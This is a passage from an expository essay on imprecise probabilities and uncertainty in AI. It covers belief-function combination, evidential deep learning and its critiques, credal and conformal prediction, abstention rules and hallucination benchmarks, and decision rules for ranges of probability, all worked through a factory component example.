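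For the component, Yager's rule gives failure a range of 20% to 65%, and Dempster's gives 31% to 46%. Much of that difference comes from how the two rules treat the 0.35 of mass in conflict. A system that combines sources should probably report the amount of conflict with its result, since a user cannot recover it from the final masses.

### Evidence counted twice

Dempster's rule also requires the sources to be independent, which is easier to violate without noticing. Suppose two engineers report on the same eight trials, and a colleague combines their reports as if they were independent. The range for failure shrinks from 10–30% to 6–10%, although nobody has tested another component. The same could happen to a user who combines the answers of several language models with overlapping training data.

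Dempster's rule can mislead even when the trials are separate. If a second batch of eight components also has one failure, the observed failure rate over both batches is 2 in 16, or 12.5%. Adding up the counts before assigning the masses gives a range of 11% to 22%. Combining the two batches with Dempster's rule again gives 6% to 10%, which excludes the observed rate. The rule treats each batch as separate evidence about what the next component will do, when both batches are really evidence about the failure rate that all the components share. So the rule isn't justified just because the trials are independent, and the engineer also has to ask what the evidence is about.

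### Neural networks that report evidence

Researchers used belief functions in machine learning long before language models. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2022) credits Thierry Denoeux and co-workers with much of this work, including methods for clustering and for classifying a case by its nearest neighbours. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) brought the idea to deep neural networks in a form that became popular.

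Where an ordinary classifier outputs a probability for each class, Sensoy and colleagues' network outputs an amount of evidence, which can be any number from zero up. With *K* classes and evidence *e*₁ to *e*ₖ, let *S* be the total evidence plus *K*. The mass on class *i* is *e*ᵢ/*S*, and the undivided mass is *K*/*S*. If the evidence is 1 for failure and 7 for survival, *S* is 10 and the masses are the engineer's 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2.

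The same output also defines a second-order probability. Adding one to each count gives Beta(2,8), the same distribution the engineer got from Laplace's rule. The network never assigns mass to intermediate sets, so it could not represent the alarm's "crack or burnout".

These methods are appealing largely because they need little computation. According to *probly* (2026), they need one pass through one network, while many alternatives need repeated passes or several trained networks. Early results were also good. Sensoy and colleagues trained an evidential network on handwritten digits, and it reached 99.3% accuracy, compared with 99.4% for an ordinary network. When they then showed it letters, its uncertainty was closer to the maximum than that of the other methods they tested. When they gradually rotated an image of the digit 1, the ordinary network confidently classified it as a 2, while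 the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees.

However, "evidence" means something different here. The engineer's 1 and 7 are counts of components that someone tested. When a network outputs 1 and 7 for a photograph of a component, those numbers are not counts of tests. They reflect how much information the network has only if its training rewards outputs that do so.

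### Why outcomes do not teach a network its own ignorance

Sensoy and colleagues trained the network on its squared error, averaged over the second-order distribution that it reports. Suppose the true chance of failure is 20% and the network's mean is right. Its expected loss then works out as

0.32 + 0.32/(*S* + 1).

With *S* = 10 the loss is 0.349, and with *S* = 1,002 it is 0.320. Reporting more evidence always lowers the loss, however few components the network was trained on. To counter this, Sensoy and colleagues added a penalty on evidence for the wrong classes, which moves the network's output back toward "I do not know".

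Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argued in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that a penalty of this general type cannot fix the problem. A network can learn a failure rate because the training data contain failures and survivals, but the data do not show how unsure the network should be, which depends on the network's own state rather than on the components.

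Bengs and colleagues asked for two properties that seem hard to give up. On average, the reported uncertainty should fall as the sample grows, and it should disappear as the sample becomes infinite. They proved that with no penalty, or a light enough one, the network does best by reporting complete certainty at every sample size. With a heavy enough penalty, the uncertainty never disappears. The proofs may not cover some penalties between these two ranges, but they expected tighter bounds to narrow any gap.

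In their simulations, the uncertainty of the best report depended heavily on the penalty weight. They measured uncertainty on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to about 9.97 (complete ignorance). After ten tosses of a fair coin, the best report scored 0 under a penalty weight of 0.00001 and 9.96 under a weight of 10. Under the heavier weight, the score fell with more tosses but was still 4.87 after 100,000. The scores were much the same for a coin that landed heads 5% of the time.

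Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that several popular versions of evidential deep learning train the network toward a target that does not depend on the number of training cases. In the versions with a logarithmic loss, the total evidence at the target is one divided by the penalty weight.

If one in eight components fails and the developer sets the penalty weight to 1/8, the ideal network outputs evidence of 1 for failure and 7 against, and it would output the same after eight million trials with that failure rate. If the developer sets the weight to 1/1,000, the network outputs 125 and 875, and the range for failure narrows from 10–30% to about 12.5–12.7%. The masses of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 could come from an engineer's eight trials or from a developer's choice of setting, and a user who sees only the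 masses cannot tell which.

The method can still be useful despite these results. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, distinguish relative from absolute uncertainty. To pick out unfamiliar images, a network only has to give them higher uncertainty than familiar ones, whatever the size of the numbers. The paper's analysis, which also covers predictions of quantities and counts, found that the numbers do not faithfully measure absolute uncertainty. This fits Shen and colleagues' view that the method works mainly as a detector of unfamiliar inputs. Such a detector would give an overseer little help in judging whether an undivided mass of 0.2 was large or small.

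Shen and colleagues' remedy is to reintroduce uncertainty about the model. They train several networks on random resamples of the data, so that the networks disagree more when the dataset is small, and then train one evidential network to imitate the group. This improved results on practical tests but reduces the computational savings.

### Replies and repairs since 2025

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) give the most developed recent defence in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*. They interpret the network's evidence as counts it has learned to assign to each input, and the penalty as a setting for how much weight each observation should get. Smets's equal split is then the special case in which the classes have equal prior probabilities. They also treat the 2 in the engineer's *S* = 8 + 2 as an adjustable prior strength, much as Walley did with *s*.

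This explains what the method calculates, but Liu and colleagues accept the critics' main point, that the reported uncertainty does not fall to zero even with unlimited data. They attribute this to the method's use of a single set of network weights, which means it cannot represent doubt about whether those weights are right. Yet that doubt is what more training data should reduce, and it is a large part of what a user would want to know.

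*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) keeps the method but claims less for it, accepting that, in theory, its training does not produce a properly shaped distribution. It uses a penalty and stops training early to keep the network from becoming certain, and treats the result as a useful stand-in for uncertainty. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) instead derives a new training objective from possibility theory, which uses scores like the possibility scores in Yang and colleagues' prompts. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) repeats the conclusion that evidential deep learning is unsuitable for measuring a network's ignorance. It adds that researchers have few principled tests of whether any second-order report can be trusted, and proposes one.

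### Networks that predict sets

Random-set models are closer to Dempster and Shafer's original idea because they can put mass on any group of answers. Manchingal and colleagues report that random-set neural networks do this for classification, including text classification. In 2025, Mubashar and colleagues extended the approach to language generation with a model that predicts over sets of possible next tokens.

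Such a model could in principle handle the earlier case, in which some adapters preferred to begin an answer with "special" and others with "Special", by putting its mass on the pair without dividing it between the two. But the number of sets is a problem. Ten classes form 1,023 non-empty sets, which a network can manage, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens forms more than 10^30,000. A language model can use only a tiny selection of them, and it cannot represent ignorance about a group that the selection leaves out.

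*Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) combines evidential networks with credal sets. Each network estimates how many training examples of each class resemble the new input, so an unfamiliar input gets low counts. The credal version trains three networks from different random starting points, takes one exact distribution from each, and treats all weighted averages of the three as a credal set. It therefore measures ignorance by the disagreement between networks instead of by any one network's estimated counts, which avoids the most direct form of Bengs and colleagues' criticism.

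If the total uncertainty is too high, the system abstains and reports whether the main cause is randomness in the outcome or lack of knowledge. Otherwise it returns the smallest set of labels whose lower probability reaches a target (95% in the experiments). The table compares the credal version with an ordinary group of three networks on three sets of images. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

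| | Digits (10 classes) | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary group | 99.0% | 84.1% | 59.9% |
| Accuracy, credal version | 99.4% | 86.4% | 62.8% |
| Calibration error, ordinary group | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Calibration error, credal version | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Average number of labels returned, credal version | 2.3 | 5.3 | 73 |

The credal version was more accurate and somewhat better at spotting unfamiliar images. Its calibration was much worse, perhaps partly because it uses lower probabilities, which are cautious by design, as its confidence. The sets of labels contained the right answer at least 98% of the time, but on CIFAR-100 they did so by including most of the labels. With other network designs the average set was nearly vacuous, holding almost 99 of the 100 labels.

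The interval version saves computation by using one network. It multiplies each class's probability by any factor between 1 and some larger limit, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With a limit of 2.58, for example, a probability of 20% gets a range of 9% to 39%. Both of the factory's component types would get this same range, because every 20% does under that limit. The system sets the limit from the predicted probabilities and the 95% target, neither of which shows how many components the factory has tested. With the network design used in the table, the interval version returned all ten labels for every digit and every CIFAR-10 image.

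The credal version has a different problem. Caprio and colleagues use an estimate of total uncertainty that grows with the number of networks, and they note that the system always abstains once it has as many networks as classes. There are only two classes here, failure and survival, so a system with two or more networks would abstain on every component, including the type with 1,000 trials.

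## Abstention and selective prediction

A system that abstains on every component in a factory never makes a wrong prediction, but it is useless. When a system should abstain depends on how harmful a wrong prediction would be compared with no prediction.

### An act and not a state of belief

Abstention is an action, while a credence gap is a state of belief, and either can occur without the other. Someone who knows that a coin is fair has an exact credence of 50% in heads, but may sensibly refuse to predict the next toss. An engineer whose credence that a new component will fail is no more exact than 10% to 30% may still follow interval dominance and predict that it will survive. So whether a system answers or abstains does not show whether it has an exact credence.

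A system can decline to predict whether a component will fail and still report a 20% probability that it will. Most research on abstention concerns questions with a right answer, such as whether the component will fail, rather than requests for a probability.

### Chow's rule

In papers published in 1957 and 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should reject a character instead of naming it. Suppose the penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer, and *d* for abstaining. If the chance of error is *e*, the average penalty for answering is also *e*, so the machine should answer only when *e* is at most *d*. If several answers are possible, it need only consider the most probable one, which has the smallest chance of error.

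A prediction that the new component will survive has a 20% chance of being wrong. The system should abstain if abstaining is a tenth as bad as an error, and answer if abstaining is a quarter as bad. The older type also has a 20% chance of failing, so a system that applies Chow's rule to exact probabilities makes the same decision for both, even though one estimate rests on eight trials and the other on a thousand.

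Ranges do separate the two types. The table uses the ranges from Walley's model.

| Cost of abstaining (*d*) | Either type, exact 0.2 | New type, 0.1 to 0.3 | Older type, 0.1996 to 0.2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain |
| 0.15 | Abstain | Unsettled | Abstain |
| 0.25 | Answer | Unsettled | Answer |
| 0.35 | Answer | Answer | Answer |

When *d* lies between the ends of the range, Chow's rule leads to answering under some members of the credal set and abstaining under others, so the system needs another principle to choose between them. For the older type, this happens only if *d* falls within an interval 0.002 wide.

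Somebody has to choose *d*, and the right value depends on what happens after the system abstains. If the system passes the component to an inspector, *d* should account for the inspector's time and the chance that the inspector is wrong.

The simple version of the rule also assumes that all errors cost the same. Suppose a component that fails in service costs the factory 10, while scrapping a sound one costs 1. On average, treating the new component as sound then costs 0.2 × 10 = 2, and scrapping it costs 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The factory should scrap it unless abstaining costs less than 0.8, even though the component will probably survive.

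### Coverage and risk

A selective predictor's coverage is the share of questions it answers, and its risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the confidence threshold for answering lowers coverage and, if more confident answers are more often correct, also lowers risk. Plotting risk against coverage at every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve.

Suppose the factory has 1,000 components in stock. Of these, 400 have a 5% chance of failing, 400 have a 20% chance and 200 have a 40% chance. A system that estimates these chances correctly can predict survival for all the components, or only for the safer ones.

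| Components it answers on | Coverage | Risk | Total cost if *d* = 0.1 | Total cost if *d* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 18% | 180 | 180 |
| Those with a 5% or 20% chance of failing | 80% | 12.5% | 120 | 160 |
| Those with a 5% chance | 40% | 5% | 80 | 200 |
| None | 0% | none | 100 | 300 |

In each case, following Chow's rule costs the factory least. A lower risk is not always better, since at *d* = 0.3 the system with a 5% risk costs the factory more than the one with an 18% risk.

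The curve depends only on how the system ranks the questions. A system that put the three chances of failure at 2%, 10% and 30% would rank them in the same order and so have the same curve. But if it applied Chow's rule with *d* = 0.1, it would also answer on the middle group, and the expected cost would be 120 instead of 80. A good ranking therefore gives the factory good options, but the system needs to be calibrated to choose well among them by itself.

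Goloburda and colleagues compared confidence scores using a curve of this kind. They removed a model's least confident answers step by step and measured the quality of the remaining answers. They stopped after removing 75%, because a system that rejects everything is impractical.

### Conformal prediction sets

A selective predictor gives one answer or none. Conformal prediction can return a set of answers that contains the right one with a frequency the developers choose. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Caprio, Stutz and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. Developers take a trained model and a calibration set of cases with known answers. For each case, they score how well the right answer fits the model's prediction, for example by using the probability the model gave that answer. They then pick a threshold that most of these scores reach.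 For a new case, the system returns every answer whose score reaches the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. Suppose the new case is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every order of the cases is equally probable. The score of its right answer is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls below the threshold at most 10% of the time. This guarantee holds even for a poor model, although a poor model will return large sets.

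Suppose a model gives every component an 80% chance of survival, and the developers calibrate it on 99 components of the older type, 20 of which failed. The right answer's score is 0.2 for those 20 and 0.8 for the rest. The threshold is the tenth-lowest score, which is 0.2. Both outcomes score at least that much, so the system returns "fails or survives" for every new component, which amounts to abstaining. With a target of 75%, the threshold is the 25th-lowest score, which is 0.8, and the system returns "survives".

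Eight trials are too few for a useful 90% guarantee. Even if the developers set the threshold at the lowest of the eight scores, the ninth component's score could fall below it one time in nine, or 11%, which is more than the 10% allowed. The system therefore has to return both outcomes, regardless of the trial results. With a target of 75%, the threshold is the second-lowest score, and the system returns "survives" because only one of the eight components failed.

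The guarantee is an average over all the samples of eight, and all the ninth components, that the factory might have drawn, so it does not mean that this component has at least a 75% chance of surviving. If half of all such components fail, most samples of eight will contain two or more failures, and the system will return both outcomes and be right. About 3.5% of samples will contain at most one failure, and the system will then return "survives" and be wrong half the time. The guarantee holds because such samples are rare, but it does not limit the error rate for a factory that has drawn one.

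A model can also meet an average accuracy target while doing badly on one group. Suppose 90% of the components in stock have a 5% chance of failing, the other 10% have a 50% chance, and the model cannot tell the two groups apart. If it predicts that every component will survive, it is right for 90.5% of the stock, which meets a 90% target, but for only half of the weaker group. Calibrating each group separately would help if the developers knew which components belonged to which group and had tested enough of each.

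Sets of answers based on lower probabilities, like those the credal classifier returned, have a weaker guarantee than conformal sets. Caprio, Stutz and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only for the distributions in the credal set, which may not include the true one. They use conformal prediction to build the credal set, so that it contains the true distribution with a chosen frequency.

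This requires calibration cases whose labels are probabilities, such as the share of doctors who gave each diagnosis for a scan. With a limited number of doctors, the guarantee applies to the panel's combined opinion, which may differ from the truth. The method doesn't suit the component, because the factory sees only whether each one fails, not its probability of failing.

### Why models guess

Language models often answer when under Chow's rule they should abstain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open-weight model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

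Part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation concerns the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the data contain no errors.

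Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" in such cases, but most tests discourage it. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point and "I don't know" has none. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The other, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its grading guide "I don't know" might still score below a fair answer that contained a false claim. Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still has a better chance of earning points when the search finds nothing.

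Kalai and colleagues doubt that special tests for false claims will change much while the main tests reward guessing. They propose that ordinary tests state a confidence target *t* in their instructions. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0, but an error loses *t*/(1 − *t*). A model with a probability *p* of being right then expects a score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

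which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper prints 2 for this target, but its formula gives 3.) The table applies the scheme to the prediction that the new component will survive.

| Target (*t*) | Charge for an error | Expected score if survival has probability 0.8 | Expected score over the range 0.7 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
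| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | −2.0 to 0 |

This is Chow's rule written as exam scoring. Compared with a right answer, abstaining loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + *t*/(1 − *t*) = 1/(1 − *t*) points. Abstaining therefore loses 1 − *t* times as many points as an error, so a target of *t* = 0.75 corresponds to *d* = 0.25.

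Some school exams have long penalized errors, but Kalai and colleagues also want testers to announce the penalty. Otherwise, a cautious model and a bold one may each be best under a different penalty, and developers have no agreed way to choose between them. If testers announce the target, they can also repeat the same questions at several values of *t*. As the target rises, a model that follows the rule should answer fewer questions and make fewer mistakes.

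The argument proves that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, but not that such grading is the main reason models guess. The scheme also treats all errors as equally serious, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A wrong birthday would lose as many points as a wrong dose of medicine.

### A test that charges for errors

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 factual questions across 42 topics. Its overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with refusals counted as zero, so it ranges from −100 to 100. An error loses as much as a right answer gains, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the benchmark, reported at launch that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

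In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 of the test, which drops questions that had become too easy or were already public, and corrects ambiguous ones. Scores fell by two points on average. The company also includes the test in its general index of model ability, where accuracy on the test counts for 10% of the index and avoiding false answers counts for 5%. This partly does what Kalai and colleagues asked for, because wrong answers now affect a model's place in a mainstream ranking.

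Before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 came out, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. The published figures are enough to estimate how often Carbon and Fable 5.1 answered correctly, answered wrongly or abstained, and how they would have scored under different penalties for wrong answers.

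| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or answered in part | 37% | 10% |
| Error rate among full answers | 7% | 24% |
| Score with no charge for errors | 59 | 68 |
| Score with a charge of 1 (the actual score) | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a charge of 3 | 45 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 wins if errors carry no penalty, and Carbon wins by a wide margin if the penalty is 3. The last row is only a rough guide, because a model that knew about the higher penalty might have declined to answer more often. The table also doesn't show which model is better at recognising its own mistakes, since it gives only one point on each model's risk-coverage curve. Fable 5.1 might match Carbon if it answered as few questions.

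A newer version of a model can move along the curve without improving the overall score. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. But the share it answered wrongly also rose by about 1.8 percentage points, so the two models scored the same. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer instead of 1, the older model would have scored higher.

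The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than declining or answering in part, out of all the questions it did not get right. A model that answered 99 questions correctly and one incorrectly would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

The lowest rate on the version 1.1 page was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, although only Claude Fable 5.2 beat Astra on accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and Zhang wrote their paper at OpenAI, so the company had heard the case against guessing more than a year earlier. Such large differences between leading models suggest that how often a model abstains depends partly on its developer's choices.

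### Changing the prompt

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve how existing models choose when to abstain by changing only the prompt. The prompt asks the model for its confidence, states the score for each outcome, and adds five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence". In the main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. If *p* is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*), which is higher than 0.4 when *p* is above 0.7.

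Any model can lower its error rate by refusing more often. To see whether the refusals were well chosen, Zong and colleagues had the models give a best guess after each refusal. They used PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. Each table cell gives coverage, then the error rate among the answers.

| | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97%, 53.3% | 99.9%, 44.4% | 96%, 68.3% |
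| Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29%, 22.0% | 70%, 32.5% | 0.2%, 12.1% |
| Least confident answers removed | 56%, 32.3% | 71%, 33.0% | 45%, 57.1% |
| I-CALM | 56%, 35.5% | 71%, 32.2% | 45%, 51.5% |

A simple instruction to admit uncertainty made Llama refuse almost everything. I-CALM avoided this, but it did not clearly beat simply asking for a confidence figure and discarding the least confident answers. Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM's refusals were on average 28.7% better at picking out wrong answers. That average combines a loss of 8% on GPT-5 mini with gains of 16% on Gemini and 78% on Llama, the oldest of the three models.

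Each part of the prompt affected GPT-5 mini's results. Without the payoffs, coverage rose from 56% to 76% and the error rate from 36% to 43%. Without the request for a confidence figure, coverage fell to 25%, and the model withheld many answers it would have got right. Without the principles, coverage rose to 68% and the error rate to 42%.

The models did not adjust to rewards and penalties as Chow's rule prescribes. With a penalty of 1 for errors, GPT-5 mini abstained on 48% of the questions it would have got wrong. With a penalty of 100, it abstained on 47% of them, although it should then have answered only when it was more than 99.4% sure. When "I don't know" earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, the model should never have answered, but it answered about two thirds of the questions it could get right.

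These results come from small models, and stronger ones may respond better. But the results suggest that telling models in a test's instructions that wrong answers will be penalized, as Kalai and colleagues propose, may do little until developers also train models with such penalties.

### Questions that a model should not answer

AA-Omniscience and PopQA contain only questions with known answers, so a model with complete factual knowledge would never need to abstain on them. *AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), covers questions that even such a model should not answer directly. Some have no known answer, while others leave out a necessary detail or rest on a false premise.

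Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets and found that larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. The decline appeared even in mathematics and science, which such training focuses on. A carefully written system prompt helped but did not solve the problem.

One likely reason is that training for reasoning usually rewards models for a correct final answer but not for noticing that a problem has no answer. That would be the same incentive that Kalai and colleagues found in tests. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 24% may not hold for current systems, but the incentive will remain wherever developers grade only the final answer.

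### What a refusal leaves out

If a system says "I don't know" when the factory asks about a component, the factory cannot tell what to do next. The factory may have run too few trials, in which case it should run more. The outcome may depend on chance, as it largely does for the older type, in which case more trials will not help. The factory may have forgotten to say which period it means. Or the system may have the answer but be withholding it, perhaps because the manufacturer's test results are confidential. Zong and colleagues also separate refusals due to uncertainty from those due to safety rules, which could stop a system from explaining how to make a component fail even if it was certain of the answer.

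A confidence threshold does not separate these cases, and it works less well when they occur together. On questions with a single right answer, the best of the 16 methods that Goloburda and colleagues tested scored 0.64 out of 1. When they mixed in unclear questions and questions with several right answers, that method's score fell to 0.38, and no method scored above 0.43.

Abstaining also hides partial knowledge. When GPT-5 mini abstained under the I-CALM prompt and then had to guess, about one guess in five was right. When the prompt simply told it to say "I don't know" if uncertain, more than a third of the withheld guesses were right, and these made up over half of all the right answers it could have given. A user who could easily check an answer might have preferred the guess with a warning.

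Abstaining withholds even more information in the component example. If abstaining is treated as a tenth as bad as an error, the system should not predict survival under Chow's rule, even though survival is four times as likely as failure. Factory staff who are told only "I don't know" cannot distinguish this component from one with a 50% chance of failing, or from one that nobody has ever tested. The system could decline to predict the outcome and still report that one of eight components failed and that it estimates the chance of failure at between 10% and 30%.

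## Choosing what to do with a range of probabilities

A factory told that a component's probability of failure is between 10% and 30% still has to decide what to do with it. Suppose the factory has three options. It can keep the component in service, which costs 100 if the component fails and nothing if it survives. It can replace the component now for 16. Or it can pay 12 for an inspector who never makes a mistake to look for a fault, plus 16 for a replacement if there is one. If the probability of failure is *p*, the expected loss is 100*p* for keeping the component, 16 for replacing it and 12 + 16*p* for inspecting it.

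At exactly 20%, the losses are 20 for keeping the component, 16 for replacing it and 15.2 for inspecting it, so the factory should inspect. Keeping has the lowest loss when *p* is below about 14%, inspecting from there to 25%, and replacing above 25%. The range from 10% to 30% overlaps all three bands, so the factory needs a rule for choosing.

### One decision under several rules

| Expected loss | Keep | Replace | Inspect |
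|---|---|---|---|
| If *p* is 0.1 | 10 | 16 | 13.6 |
| If *p* is 0.2 | 20 | 16 | 15.2 |
| If *p* is 0.3 | 30 | 16 | 16.8 |
| Worst over the range | 30 | 16 | 16.8 |
| Greatest regret over the range | 14 | 6 | 3.6 |

Under the worst-case rule, the factory compares the worst-case cost of each option and replaces the component. For the older type, whose range is only 0.002 wide, inspection costs about 15.2 at worst, so the factory inspects. With only a single figure of 20% for both types, the factory could not justify treating them differently.

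Minimax regret is a less pessimistic rule, which picks the option whose greatest regret is smallest. An option's regret at a given probability is its expected loss minus that of the best option at that probability. At 10%, keeping is best, and the regrets are 6 for replacing and 3.6 for inspecting. At 30%, replacing is best, and the regrets are 14 for keeping and 0.8 for inspecting. The factory therefore inspects, because the greatest regret from inspecting is only 3.6.

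Other rules only narrow the choice. E-admissibility, associated with Levi, permits any option that is best under at least one member of the credal set, so here it permits all three. Maximality permits an option unless a single alternative beats it under every member. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler ranks E-admissibility as stricter than maximality, which permits everything E-admissibility does and sometimes more, and ranks interval dominance as looser still.

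The price of the inspector shows how the rules differ.

| Rule | Inspector costs 12 | Inspector costs 14 | Inspector costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability of 0.2 | Inspect | Replace | Inspect |
| Worst-case rule | Replace | Replace | Inspect |
| Minimax regret | Inspect | Inspect | Inspect |
| E-admissibility | Any | Keep or replace | Inspect |
| Maximality | Any | Any | Inspect |

At a price of 14, inspection is never the cheapest option. Replacing is cheaper than inspection when *p* is above 12.5%, and keeping is cheaper when *p* is below about 17%. E-admissibility therefore excludes inspection, but maximality permits it, because neither alternative is cheaper across the whole range.

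Minimax regret still recommends inspection at that price, although no probability in the range makes it the best choice. The recommendation also depends on an option the factory will not take, which is keeping the component uninspected. If a regulation banned that option, the greatest regret would be 2.8 for inspecting and 0.4 for replacing, so the factory would replace the component.

If an inspector costs 5, inspecting has an expected loss of 6.6 to 9.8, compared with at least 10 for keeping and 16 for replacing. Inspecting is therefore the best choice under all the rules, and the width of the range doesn't affect the choice.

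The recommendations also depend on where the range ends. With *s* = 1 instead of 2 in Walley's model, the range for the new type is 11% to 22%. Inspection costs less than 15.6 at worst, so the worst-case rule favours it over replacement. Whether the component is inspected or replaced therefore depends on the value of *s*, which can't be determined from the eight trials. Exact probabilities have the same weakness. An engineer whose starting assumption gave 27% would replace the component, while one who got 18% would inspect it.

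### Caution and asking a person

In this example, admitting ignorance and acting cautiously leads the system to consult people less, though one might expect the opposite. The system calls the inspector if it has an exact credence of 20%, but if it has a range of 10% to 30% and uses the worst-case rule, it replaces the component without asking anyone.

Under this rule, more ignorance strengthens the case for acting without asking a person. If the range is 0 to 1, inspection costs 28 at worst, while replacement still costs 16. The rule chooses the option with the lowest worst-case cost, and asking a person lowers that cost only if asking is cheap enough and the person can act on the answer. For the same range, minimax regret favours inspection, with a greatest regret of 12 against 16 for replacement, but that result also depends on the prices.

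Developers who want a system to consult people when it is unsure therefore cannot rely on caution to make it do so. They could require consultation, or count benefits that this calculation leaves out, such as the chance that the inspector notices a problem nobody had listed.

### Two bets that guarantee five dollars

Elga argues that rational credences can't be inexact, because none of the available rules for choosing with a range of probabilities is acceptable. He imagines someone who offers you two bets on a claim, one right after the other, and tells you about both in advance.

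| | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 |

You care only about money, and your opinion of the claim will not change between the bets. Taking just one bet can be reasonable if you are confident enough about the claim. But refusing both leaves you $5 worse off than accepting both, whatever happens, and you can see this beforehand. Elga takes it as obvious that no perfectly rational person would refuse both.

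Someone with an exact credence *p* always finds at least one of the bets attractive. Bet A is worth 15 − 25*p* dollars, so it is attractive when *p* is below 60%. Bet B is worth 25*p* − 10 dollars, so it is attractive when *p* is above 40%. Every value of *p* meets at least one of these conditions.

With a range of 10% to 80%, bet A has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50, and bet B between −$7.50 and $10. It seems natural to treat each bet as optional, which means you may refuse both. The same problem arises with the engineer's narrower range. Suppose bet A loses $75 if the component fails and wins $25 if it survives, while bet B wins $85 if it fails and loses $15 if it survives. Each bet has an expected value between −$5 and $15, so you may again refuse both, even though together they guarantee $10.

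Some defenders of ranges accept that a rational person may refuse both bets. Levi did, arguing that nobody has to use the same probability from the range for two separate decisions. Elga quotes Teddy Seidenfeld on a remark attributed to General George C. Marshall, that a coward is someone who will take neither side of a bet at certain odds. Seidenfeld would not say whether that is cowardice, but he was "sure that cowards may be rational".

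A stricter rule can prevent the double refusal. Under the midpoint rule, for example, you would treat a range of 10% to 80% as 45%, so a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true would be worth exactly $45 to you. Elga objects that if the evidence is too poor to support a credence of exactly 45%, it is also too poor to support a price of exactly $45.

He then considers rules that link the two choices. Under one such rule, refusing bet A would narrow your range to 60–80%, so you would then accept bet B. This would require you to change your opinion without new evidence. In his example, you could become confident of rain by choosing to put on a poncho.

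Elga argues against the proposals that you should plan to accept B when you refuse A, or judge the pair of choices as a sequence. He gives the example of Sally, who cares only about money. If she has refused A, her choice about B has the same possible payoffs as it would if nobody had offered her A. He therefore sees no reason why refusing B should be irrational only in the first case. He also considers a bare rule against breaking plans unfounded.

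### Looking ahead to the second bet

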